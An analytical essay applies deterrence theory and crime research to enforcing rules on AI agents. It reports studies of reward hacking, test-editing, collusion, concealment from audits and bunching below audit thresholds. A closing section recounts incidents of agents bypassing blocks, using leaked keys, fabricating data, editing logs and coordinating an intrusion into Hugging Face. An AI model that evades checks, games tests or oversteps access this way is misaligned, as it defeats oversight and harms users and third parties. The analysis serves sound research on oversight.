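Severe penalties can also increase the harm from each violation. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler argued that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. A maximum penalty for every violation gives offenders no reason to choose a less harmful one, as with the flat fine on small and big lies. Stigler used the term "marginal deterrence" for the deterrent effect of penalizing worse violations more heavily.

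Suppose sales agents can tell a small lie, which costs a customer 40, or a large one, which costs 200. Fifty of the agents would gain 25 from a small lie and 32 from a large one. Another fifty would gain 15 from a small lie and 18 from a large one. Each agent has a deposit of 100, which is the most the platform can take.

| Chance of detection | Fine for a small lie | Fine for a large lie | What the agents do | Violations | Harm |
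|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 50 tell large lies, 50 are honest | 50 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 60 | 100 | 100 tell small lies | 100 | 4,000 |
| 40% | 70 | 100 | 100 are honest | 0 | 0 |

If every lie carries the maximum fine, the expected penalty is 20 per lie. The agents with less to gain stop lying, but the others tell large lies, because a large lie leaves them 12 ahead and a small one only 5. Reducing the fine for small lies to 60 leads the agents who had stopped to lie again, so the number of violations doubles. Harm still falls by 60%, because nobody tells large lies any more. A platform that judged its rules by the violation rate would choose the maximum fine for every lie, even though that policy causes more harm.

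The last row shows another advantage of certainty. The difference between the expected penalties for small and large lies is the chance of detection multiplied by the difference between the fines. Raising the chance of detection therefore deters lying in general and also widens the gap between the expected penalties. Raising the fines can't do both once the larger fine has reached its limit.

California's 1994 "three strikes" law provides some human evidence. People with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced a sentence of at least 25 years for a third felony, which could be fairly minor. In *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008), Radha Iyengar estimated that the law reduced participation in crime by 28% among people who faced a third strike, but raised the chance that their crimes were violent by 9 percentage points, as Stigler's argument predicts. Whether total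 harm fell depends on how much worse the violent crimes were.

If an AI agent cares only about its access to a platform and expects a permanent ban for a minor violation it has already committed, it has nothing more to lose by committing a major one or hiding the first. Short suspensions for minor violations would let the threat of a ban deter worse behaviour.

### Detection and what follows it

Research on human crime mostly suggests that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. *Five Things About Deterrence*, the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes the certainty of being caught as a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. It also quotes Nagin's warning that deterrent effects range from none to seemingly very large. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed economic research,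 mainly from the previous twenty years, and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good lawful jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. The research company NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its likelihood but ahead of its severity.

One of the better natural experiments on policing followed the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, when the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) compared car thefts on those blocks with thefts elsewhere, and estimated that the guards reduced theft on their own blocks by about 75%. The police were posted because of the bombing, so their placement was not simply a response to local crime.

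David Lee and Justin McCrary studied severity by following young people in Florida as they turned 18 and became subject to much harsher adult sentences. If sentence length mattered greatly, their offending should have dropped sharply at 18. Lee and McCrary estimated that the odds of offending fell by only about 2%, and they could rule out a fall of 11% or more. Teenagers may be unusually impulsive, or unaware of how sentences change at 18, so this doesn't prove that an AI agent would ignore a fine whose exact amount is in its instructions.

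"Certainty" combines the chance that somebody detects a violation (d) and the chance that punishment follows detection (s). Becker's p is their product, d × s. A platform can reach a p of 20% by detecting one violation in five and punishing every one it detects, or by detecting every violation and punishing one in five. Nagin's 2017 chapter *Deterrence* limits the claim about certainty to the certainty of apprehension.

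One reason for the distinction is that detection can be costly in itself. A person whom the police arrest may lose a job and the respect of neighbours, whatever a court later decides. Calling these informal costs K, the expected cost of a violation is

d × (K + s × F).

Suppose a sales operator caught lying is always fined 60 and also loses 100 in business once the lie is exposed. If inspectors detect 20% of lies, the expected cost of a lie is 0.2 × 160 = 32. Doubling the fine raises this to 44, while doubling the detection rate raises it to 64. If the platform instead detects and publicises every lie but fines only one in five, the expected cost is 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 112, even though the probability of a fine, Becker's p, is still 20%.

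AI agents could be unusual in both respects. A platform that logs every action may detect many violations at low cost, so the missing step may be punishment after detection. But K could be close to zero for an agent that nobody recognises from one job to the next. The informal costs would then fall on the operator, and only if customers knew who the operator was.

### Hawaii's swift and certain sanctions

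The best-known attempt to replace severity with certainty is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, which Judge Steven Alm started in 2004. People on probation live in the community instead of prison as long as they follow rules such as staying off drugs. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, report that under ordinary probation, drug tests were often infrequent and results came back slowly. Most violations had no consequences, but a few unlucky people were sent to prison for months or years.

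Hawken and Kleiman also point out that a high violation rate sustains itself. If courts can process 100 cases a month and probationers commit 1,000 violations, at most one in ten can lead to a sanction, which encourages more violations. If violations fall to 100, the same courts can respond to all of them. This problem could be extreme with AI agents, because they can commit violations much faster than people can review them.

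Under HOPE, a judge warned each probationer that every violation would have consequences. Probationers phoned a hotline every weekday morning to learn whether they had a drug test that day. They had about six random tests a month, while ordinary probationers had one, announced in advance. Those who failed a test were arrested immediately, usually had a hearing within 72 hours, and typically spent a few days in jail. Officers reported violations on a two-page form, and the average hearing took less than seven minutes. The programme grew from 35 people to 1,500 over four years, which gave violation rates time to fall before the courts ran out of capacity.

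Bulman, in *Hawaii HOPE*, gives the results of a one-year randomised trial:

| Outcome over one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed probation appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| New arrest | 21% | 47% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Average days of incarceration imposed | 138 | 267 |

These are large effects, and HOPE achieved them with less total punishment. Judges initially chose jail terms of different lengths for first violations, and the longer ones were no more effective. However, HOPE raised the chances of detection and of punishment after detection, made punishment faster, and required treatment for people who kept failing tests, so the trial can't show which of these changes caused the effects. Missed appointments and drug tests measure violations. Arrests are closer to a measure of harm, although they leave out undetected crimes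 and give little information about what victims lost.

A later trial did not repeat the programme's success in reducing arrests. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned just over 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) reports no significant reduction in arrests, apart from drug-related arrests at one site. Probationers on HOPE lost their probation sooner than the comparison group at two sites and later at one. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations, HOPE probationers averaged 0.50 new convictions, compared with 0.3 for those on ordinary probation. A similar programme in Delaware also failed to reduce arrests.

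The evaluators rated the implementation good to excellent, so poor implementation doesn't explain the disappointing results. The project's final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), notes that these results were consistent across the four sites even though ordinary probation differed between them. That makes it less likely that HOPE had less room for improvement because ordinary probation was better outside Hawaii. The report also found that HOPE cost significantly more than ordinary probation.

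The evidence from humans is therefore strongest for visible policing, which raises the chance of being caught. It is much weaker for the idea that responding promptly and without fail to every known violation reduces crime. A platform that automatically fines its agents for each detected violation relies mainly on the second idea.

### Frequent and rare audits in training

The closest AI test of Becker's equivalence is in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026). Wang, Du and colleagues studied a common kind of training in which one model writes answers and another, the reward model, scores them. The reward model judges quality imperfectly, so the writing model can learn to score better without answering better. One reward model in the study couldn't check facts but gave high scores to confident detail. Models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies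 97% to 100% of the time.

Wang and colleagues call the undeserved part of a score "rent". To measure it, they subtracted the average score from two larger, more accurate reward models, which stood for true quality. They then added random audits to the training of a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. An unaudited answer kept its ordinary score. An audited answer got

true quality − F × (rent − tolerance),

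with no fine if the rent was within the tolerance. They set the tolerance so that 90% of the original model's answers would have passed.

Three versions of the audit had the same expected fine, with p × F = 1 in each. Wang and colleagues call this the equal-expected-penalty line, and Becker's model predicts equal deterrence along it. An answer with 0.5 too much rent would have an expected fine of 0.5 in every version, but the actual fine would be 25 in the rarest audits and 2.5 in the most frequent ones. Two other language models compared the final answers with those of the original model on 300 prompts:

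| Audit probability (p) | Fine rate (F) | Wins against the original model | Share of the score gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

For each tenfold increase in audit probability, the win rate rose by 0.039 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065), or about four more wins in every 100 comparisons. Nearly all of the improvement came between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain because there were only three training runs per version.

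This result concerns fines that a model learns from during training. Nobody told the model about the audits, and it didn't weigh them before answering. Each training step used 512 answers, so audits at 2% checked about ten of them. At the start of training, only about one of those ten would have had enough rent to incur a fine. With audits at 20%, about 100 answers got an audit and about ten got a fine. The average push away from rent is the same at both rates, but when fines are rare, a few extreme scores dominate each step and make the training noisy. A threatened fine wouldn't have this problem if the agent knew the odds and calculated correctly.

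Better information could also explain the effect of more frequent audits, since each audit replaces a poor score with a better one even if there are no fines. When Wang and colleagues tested this at 5%, audits raised the win rate by 1.4 points without fines and 4.3 points with fines. They therefore attribute most of the effect to deterrence.

But they didn't repeat the no-fines check at 20% audits, which give the model four times as much good information. Using the accurate score for every answer, with no fines, raised the win rate by 9.1 points, so accurate scores for a fifth of the answers could plausibly account for much of the 4.8-point gain at 20%. A run with 20% audits and no fines would show how much the fines contributed.

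The experiment measured rent, which reflects violations, and judged quality, which is closer to their consequences. Audits at 2% halved the share of the gain that was rent but left judged quality almost unchanged, so the rare, severe fines would have looked successful if only rent had been measured. Judged quality is still not a measure of harm. The tests for invented facts covered only models trained without audits, so it is unknown whether frequent audits made the model more truthful. Targeted audits achieved no more per audit than random ones, and there was slight, uncertain evidence that answers clustered just below the level that triggered a targeted audit.

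### Telling an agent that somebody will check

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026) tested the effect of telling a running agent how certain punishment was. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the palindrome task said to ignore capitals and punctuation, but one test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent had to follow the specification and not edit the test file, but the instructions said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote code to pass the faulty one.

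In half of the episodes, a notice said that a human auditor would review every file change after the task. This made detection sound certain but mentioned no penalty, so in the terms used above it raised d and left the agent to guess s and F. Five models completed a total of 600 episodes. In Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, the notice reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.093 after correction for multiple tests).

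The results behind that average vary widely. The table includes two models that Ozer and Nti added after the registered experiment, and all the comparisons by model were exploratory, so they need confirmation.

| Model | Cheating without the notice | Cheating with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% (57 of 60) | 43% (26 of 60) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
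| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two Claude models never cheated, so the notice could not reduce their cheating. The notice did raise the share of cheating episodes in which the model's reasoning considered detection, from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one episode, certain detection did not deter Qwen from editing the faulty test, because it reasoned that a human auditor would understand why the fix was necessary.

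Changing the rule reduced cheating much more than the notice did. In a further 280 episodes, Ozer and Nti added a sentence to tell the agent that the specification took priority and that it should leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict in its report. None of the seven models cheated. Without that sentence, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of comparable episodes.

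This suggests that much of the cheating came from conflicting instructions, so "cheating" is a slightly harsh word for some of it. The same instruction also made reporting the conflict an acceptable outcome, so an agent could now succeed without passing every test. The clarification therefore removed the gain from cheating as well as any doubt about the rule. In Becker's terms, it reduced g, which a platform can sometimes do far more easily than it can raise p or F. The purchasing assistants also nearly always obeyed a firm rule without the threat of a fine.

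The study measured violations rather than harm, since nobody used the programs. A violation can be more dangerous if the user isn't told about it. Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, and Gemini in none of its 120. A user who reads such an explanation can correct the test before relying on the code.

### A ban with and without enforcement

A market experiment suggests that enforcement works better than stated rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (January 2026) had pairs of language models run competing firms. Each firm repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose (Cournot competition). The firms couldn't communicate, but they could still collude if each concentrated on one product and left the other to its rival.

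A simplified example with one product shows why this matters to buyers. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Two competing firms would produce 20 units each, sell them at 60 and earn a combined profit of 800. A monopolist would produce 30 units, sell them at 70 and earn 900. Monopoly therefore raises profit by 100 but leaves buyers 350 worse off. They pay 300 more for the 30 units they still buy, at 10 extra per unit, and lose 50 in value on the 10 units they no longer buy.

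Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The firms had no rules, a written ban on collusion in their instructions, or enforced rules. Under the enforced rules, a program checked for signs of market division after every round. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and in persistent cases suspended the firm from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again.

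| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the collusion score for all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference on average, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini had a higher score with it than without it (3.60 compared with 2.93). The threat of sanctions didn't prevent all collusion, though. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, almost five per run. Many firms apparently changed their behaviour only after a warning or a fine.

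The experiment doesn't separate certainty from severity, because the sanctions were frequent, prompt and heavy. It doesn't separate sanctions from advice either. In the enforced version, each firm received a notice every round with its current status, its rival's status, and advice to recover by diversifying across products and not dividing the market. The written ban also prohibited specialisation, but it included an instruction to each firm to maximise its own profit, and it provided no feedback on whether the firm was breaking the rule. The repeated notices may have helped in the same way as Ozer and Nti's extra sentence, by giving the agent exact instructions.

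The scores measure violations quite indirectly. They combine how much each firm specialises with how much one firm dominates each product, which are also the main signs that trigger sanctions. A firm can improve its score by spreading its production without making prices more competitive. In the one-product example, two firms making 15 units each look much less concentrated than one firm making 30, but the price is 70 in both cases.

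Lower profits may reflect fines as well as lower prices, so they don't show whether buyers benefited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no estimate of buyers' gains, but the simulation could provide one because it already calculates prices and output every round. Repeating the enforced version with the same notices but no fines would then show how much of any gain came from the fines.

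## Displacement and concealment

A firm in that simulated market could respond to the sanctions without reducing the harm to buyers. The third premise, that the response lowers total harm, also fails if violators move their misconduct to places where enforcement is weaker (displacement), or if they continue it and hide it better (concealment).

Criminologists classify displacement by what the offender changes:

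| What changes | What a sales agent might do |
|---|---|
| Place | Make the same misleading claim on a platform without inspectors |
| Time | Make it at hours when nobody is checking |
| Target | Make it to customers who rarely complain |
| Method | Imply the false claim instead of stating it |
| Type of offence | Describe the product honestly and add a hidden fee |

(Some also count a new offender taking over from the old one, which is replacement.)

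Displacement can leave people better off or worse off. If inspectors push agents from a false claim that costs a customer 40 to one that costs 10, and the agents lie just as often, harm falls by three quarters. If inspectors instead push them towards elderly customers who lose 100 each, harm more than doubles. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a US organisation that publishes guides for police, warns in *Assessing Displacement* that extensive or "malign" displacement can outweigh what a project achieved.

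The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, where enforcement also reduces harm in places, or from kinds of offence, that it doesn't cover. This can happen because offenders don't know exactly where enforcement stops. If a platform checks only claims about price, but agents believe it checks everything, they may become more truthful about delivery times too. An agent whose instructions list exactly what inspectors check doesn't have this uncertainty, so precise rules could reduce the benefit.

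### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a standard measure of how much crime moves. It requires crime counts from three areas, before (b) and after (a) a project. R is the area where the project takes place, D is a buffer zone around it where displaced crime would probably go, and C is a comparison area that the project shouldn't affect. The weighted displacement quotient is

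WDQ = (D_a ÷ C_a − D_b ÷ C_b) ÷ (R_a ÷ C_a − R_b ÷ C_b).

Dividing by C removes changes that would have happened anyway. If crime fell in the project area, a positive quotient means it also fell in the buffer zone, which indicates diffusion. A negative quotient indicates displacement. At −0.5, half the crimes prevented in the project area reappeared in the buffer zone, and at −1 all of them did.

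A neighbourhood project in Lancashire, England, provides a real example. It combined stricter enforcement with better lighting, fencing and work with young people.

| Crimes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Project area | 207 | 110 |
| Buffer zone | 178 | 157 |
| Comparison area | 308 | 318 |

Crime in the comparison area rose by 3.2%. If it had risen at the same rate elsewhere without the project, there would have been about 213.7 crimes in the project area and 183.8 in the buffer zone. The actual figures were lower by 103.7 and 26.8. The quotient is 26.8 ÷ 103.7, or 0.26, so for every four crimes prevented in the project area, roughly one more was prevented in the buffer zone. (The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE*, which works through this case, prints 0.411, but its formula gives 0.26.) The total net effect is the sum of the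 two reductions, about 131 fewer crimes.

The quotient doesn't measure how much of this could be chance. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that confidence intervals can't be calculated for it, and offers a measure based on differences instead. By a rough calculation that assumes crimes occur independently at random, the 95% interval for Lancashire's buffer zone runs from about 20 extra crimes to 73 fewer, so the apparent diffusion could easily be chance. The total reduction of 131 crimes is much less likely to be chance, with an interval of roughly 50 to 211.

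The buffer zone is also harder to define when studying AI agents than when studying burglars, because it can't be drawn on a map. An agent's nearest alternative to a policed website may be a different website or the same lie in different words.

### Fewer detections, the same harm

The 100 sales agents gain 10 from each misleading claim, which costs a customer 40 and carries a 20% chance of a fine of 60. Suppose they could instead make a different misleading claim that gains them only 8, costs the customer the same 40, and that inspectors catch only 5% of the time. Without fines, no agent would choose the new claim. With fines, the original claim loses an agent 2 on average, while the new one earns 8 − 0.05 × 60 = 5. Suppose 70 agents switch to the new claim and the other 30 keep making the original one.

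| | All make the original claim | 70 switch to the new claim |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 100 | 100 |
| Expected detections | 20 | 9.5 |
| Expected fines | 1,200 | 570 |
| Agents' gain before fines | 1,000 | 860 |
| Harm to customers | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Everyone together | −3,000 | −3,140 |

Detections fall by more than half, but customers lose as much as before. The total for everyone is slightly worse, because the agents have given up 140 in gains and nobody else has gained anything.

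Calculating a displacement quotient from the inspectors' records wouldn't reveal the problem either. The true quotient is −1, because instances of the original claim fell by 70 and instances of the new one rose by 70. But detections of the original claim fell from 20 to 6 and detections of the new one rose from zero to 3.5, so the recorded quotient is −0.25, which suggests that three quarters of the improvement was real. Displacement towards misconduct that is harder to detect will always look smaller in such records than it is.

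A regulator that counts violations therefore needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on what its inspectors usually look for. It could survey customers about their losses, or thoroughly review a random sample of sales, regardless of what the agent said in them. A thorough review of one sale in ten would find about ten misleading claims in either column of the table. Such a measure costs more than counting fines, but without one the regulator can't tell whether agents have stopped lying or switched to lies that its inspectors don't usually look for.

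### Does crime move around the corner?

The usual human evidence comes from hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate on the few places with the most crime. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) cites research suggesting that such places produce about half of all criminal events. Concentrating on them would be largely pointless if offenders simply moved to the next street.

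David Weisburd and colleagues tested whether crime moves elsewhere when police crack down on it. They observed the streets around a drug market and a prostitution market in Jersey City, New Jersey, during crackdowns on both. In *Does crime just move around the corner* (2006), they report that crime did not simply move, and that the surrounding areas most likely benefited. Some of the offenders they interviewed were reluctant to work on unfamiliar streets or start again without their regular customers.

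In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding to commit. Of 574 observations, 26% showed signs of displacement and 27% of diffusion. Where the studies allowed the sizes to be compared, displacement was on average smaller than the direct benefit. These percentages are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a fairly low standard. One evaluation could also contribute many observations.

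Reviews of hot-spot policing are more encouraging. *Hot spots policing effects on crime* (Braga, Papachristos and Hureau, 2012) covered 19 studies, 17 of them from the United States. Crime fell in 20 of the 25 tests, and benefits to nearby areas were more common than displacement.

But *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) points out that most of these studies were too small to detect modest displacement. The median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked for displacement only one or two blocks away. Blattman and colleagues therefore worked with the city of Bogotá on a much larger experiment. They chose 1,919 streets with security problems and randomly assigned them to more policing, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. For eight months in 2016, police increased patrols on 756 of these streets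 from about 92 minutes a day to 169. The researchers also tracked nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres of those in the experiment.

By the best estimate, the project prevented about 100 reported crimes on the streets that received it, while reported crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2%. That implies roughly 900 extra crimes on other streets, or fewer than one for every 80 nearby streets. A change that small would be unnoticeable on any single street, and a study of 30 hot spots would almost certainly miss it. The citywide increase could be due to chance, since its 90% confidence interval includes zero, but the results appear to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2–3%.

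The effect differed by type of crime. Reported property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. If the estimates are right, total crime rose, but harm fell as long as the average violent crime prevented was at least six times as harmful as the average extra property crime, which seems very likely.

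In the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion, because someone who loses the chance to start a fight may calm down, while someone who needs money will still need it elsewhere. This fits Melissa Dell's finding that Mexican drug trafficking moved to nearby municipalities after crackdowns. It also fits an experiment in India, where drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other routes. Fixed checkpoints therefore did little to reduce accidents, but checkpoints that kept moving reduced night-time accidents by about 17%.

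An AI agent's misconduct usually has a lasting motive in this sense. An agent that lies to meet a sales target still has the target after the platform blocks the lie. If the Bogotá pattern carries over to AI agents, displacement should be relatively common among them, because their misconduct is more like theft than like crimes committed in anger.

### Why software may switch more easily

Displacement among people is usually partial because switching has a cost, k. The second misleading claim earns an agent 5 after expected fines, so switching pays only if k is below 5. A human salesperson who needs an hour to learn and rehearse a new pitch may decide it isn't worth the trouble and become honest instead.

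For software, most of that effort happens once. Suppose developing and testing the new claim costs 500. A salesperson who made the claim 50 times would spend 10 each time and lose money. An operator that copied it to 100 agents, each making it 100 times, would spend 0.05 each time.

Familiarity with a place may also limit displacement less for software than for people. The offenders in Jersey City had regular customers and knew their own streets. A language model has no such ties, and it can read the rules of an unfamiliar website in seconds. A lack of alternatives also deters people, since a burglar can reach only so many houses in a night, but an agent with internet access can try many sites and methods during a single task.

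These advantages have limits. A purchasing agent whose software lets it order only from a fixed list of suppliers can't go elsewhere, however easy switching would otherwise be. If a human operator has to approve each new sales method, switching still depends on human effort and caution. Some agents also stop misbehaving when they have an acceptable alternative. When the programming agents that Ozer and Nti tested could report the faulty test instead of passing it, none of them cheated.

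Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment provides a small example of displacement by place. Penalties reduced free-riding in the group with punishment but didn't apply to the reasoning models that avoided that group.

In the lending example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, the applicant can also cheat by faking an income instead of a report of assets. Faking an income has a cost of 0.3, with the same loss of 2 if caught. A calculating applicant picks the option with the lowest total cost, including the expected penalty.

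| Chance of detection | Total cost of faking assets | Total cost of faking income | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for both | 0.3 | 0.4 | Fake assets |
| 40% for assets, 5% for income | 1.0 | 0.4 | Fake income |
| 21% for assets, 16% for income | 0.62 | 0.62 | Earn the credential (0.6) |

In the second row, the lender checks assets so thoroughly that applicants fake their incomes instead. In the third row, the lender does less checking in total, but honesty becomes the applicants' best option. Checking moderately well for every easy way to cheat can therefore achieve more than checking perfectly for one, as long as the lender knows what those ways are. This condition is hard to meet with AI agents, which may find ways to cheat that nobody has thought of.

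### Avoidance

Penalties also give violators a reason to spend effort on not being caught. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), Arun Malik pointed out that a higher fine makes avoiding detection more valuable to offenders, and that the resources they spend on it are wasted, whereas a fine is a transfer. This waste can be a reason to set fines below the maximum.

Suppose a sales agent gains 25 from a misleading claim that costs a customer 40. Inspectors catch 20% of such claims, but the agent can halve that chance by spending 5 to disguise a claim.

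| Fine | Expected cost of an open lie | Expected cost of a disguised lie | What the agent does | Detections per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 9 | Lies openly | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | Disguises the lie | 10 |
| 220 | 44 | 27 | Stops lying | 0 |

Raising the fine from 40 to 100 halves detections but doesn't prevent any lies. Customers lose 4,000 per 100 agents in both cases, and the agents now spend another 500 on disguises. The fine has to exceed 200 to stop the lying, whereas anything above 125 would be enough if the agent couldn't disguise its claims. With a deposit of less than 200, this agent would disguise its lies under any fine that makes disguise worthwhile.

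Making violations harder to hide is often better than raising the fine. If a disguise cost 20 instead of 5, a fine of 130 would deter the agent, since an open lie would cost it 26 and a disguised one 33. A platform could make hiding harder by keeping its own records of what agents do, which the agents can't edit. It could also fine concealment separately, or lower the fine for operators that report their own agents' violations.

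Criminologists call it "restrictive deterrence" when offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) consider the idea useful for AI, although they don't assume that a model in training avoids penalties for the same reasons a person does. Penalising models in training for what they write in their visible reasoning has made that reasoning less informative.

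### Audits that make silence profitable

The choice of what to audit can also encourage concealment. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that have to report how much each part of their input influenced an answer. For example, a model that recommends rejecting a job applicant might have to report how much the applicant's age mattered. A checker can test that report by changing the age several times and counting how often the recommendation changes.

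Zhang and colleagues' scoring rule deducts the square of the difference between the model's report and the checker's result. Suppose the recommendation changes half of the time, so an honest report is 0.5. With three attempts, the checker might find that it changed in none, one, two or all of them, so its result is never exactly 0.5. An honest report therefore loses 0.083 on average whenever somebody checks it.

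This small loss becomes a problem if the checker concentrates on whatever the model calls important. Suppose an honest report has a 50% chance of being checked, while a report of zero, which says that age didn't matter, is never checked. The honest report then has an expected loss of about 0.042, and the false report of zero has none. A false report of zero would lose 0.333 if checked, so checking reports of zero at random more than one time in eight would make honesty the better choice.

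Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the most profitable report. It reported 36.9% of the influences as zero to avoid scrutiny when checks depended on its reports, but was always truthful when they didn't. Making 10% of the checks independent of its reports was enough to make about 98% of the reports truthful, without increasing the number of checks. Giving the agent a bonus for reporting influences didn't work, because it then exaggerated factors that made no difference.

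They also tested five commercial language models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models almost always chose the report with the highest payoff. They mostly hid influences under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When the prompt described only the audit rule, the effect was much weaker, so these models rarely worked out the advantage of silence. However, their reports shifted in the predicted direction over repeated rounds with feedback.

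The experiment measured the accuracy of reports, not harm. But if nobody discloses that a model rejected an applicant because of their age, the applicant can't challenge it. The same incentive to conceal could arise under the incident-reporting laws described earlier. If regulators mainly inspect companies that report incidents, a company can reduce its chance of inspection by reporting fewer. Inspecting some companies that have reported none would weaken that incentive.

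### Staying just below the line

An agent that knows what triggers an audit may keep its conduct just below the trigger, as SWARM's threshold dancers are designed to do. Similarly, Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that Spanish firms clustered just below the revenue at which the tax authority begins to monitor them more closely.

Economists detect this behaviour, called bunching, by looking for an unusual number of cases just below a threshold. They fit a smooth curve to the cases further away and compare it with the number found near the threshold. Wang and colleagues applied this method to their audits of a language model in training. Besides random audits, they tried targeted ones, which checked an answer whenever one reward model scored it much higher than another did. They set the threshold for this gap so that it would have triggered audits of 5% of the original model's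 answers.

Under targeted audits, there were 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than the smooth curve predicted, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 7.5%. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was only 0.1%. However, the interval for the difference ran from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the clustering could be due to chance.

Even if the bunching was real, the model didn't escape the targeted audits overall. The share of answers that triggered one rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, because training increased the disagreement between the two reward models. Targeted audits also produced a higher judged win rate (73.1%) than random audits did at any rate tested. Bunching is therefore a plausible risk that seems to have had little effect so far. It could matter more for a capable agent that can read the exact threshold in its instructions than for a small model that learns about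 it only through its scores.

### Agents that found another route

The incidents of 2026 show how persistently some agents look for alternatives when something blocks them. Lemieux and Abouzeid collected 18 documented incidents, mostly from training and evaluation. Several follow a similar sequence:

- An agent was trying to download a dataset from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare when a security service blocked it. Within minutes, it probed the institute's website for a weakness. It then retrieved the same public file from a server that the institute used for testing.
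- An OpenAI model that needed figures on county earnings tried disposable email addresses, then searched for other people's leaked access keys and logged in with one. When that also failed to produce the data, it invented nine values and said that it had copied them from a chart.
- In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

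The largest case was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running agents in a closed environment where they could install software through an internal package repository. In May 2026, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents later used the repository to communicate. From 26 May, some agents reached the internet through a security flaw. An OpenAI team noticed problems in late May, but the company's response was inadequate.

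On 4 July, the activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' message board. Four days later, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark set it up again, and over the next five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 10 and 12 July, agents used exposed credentials and a series of unknown vulnerabilities to break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

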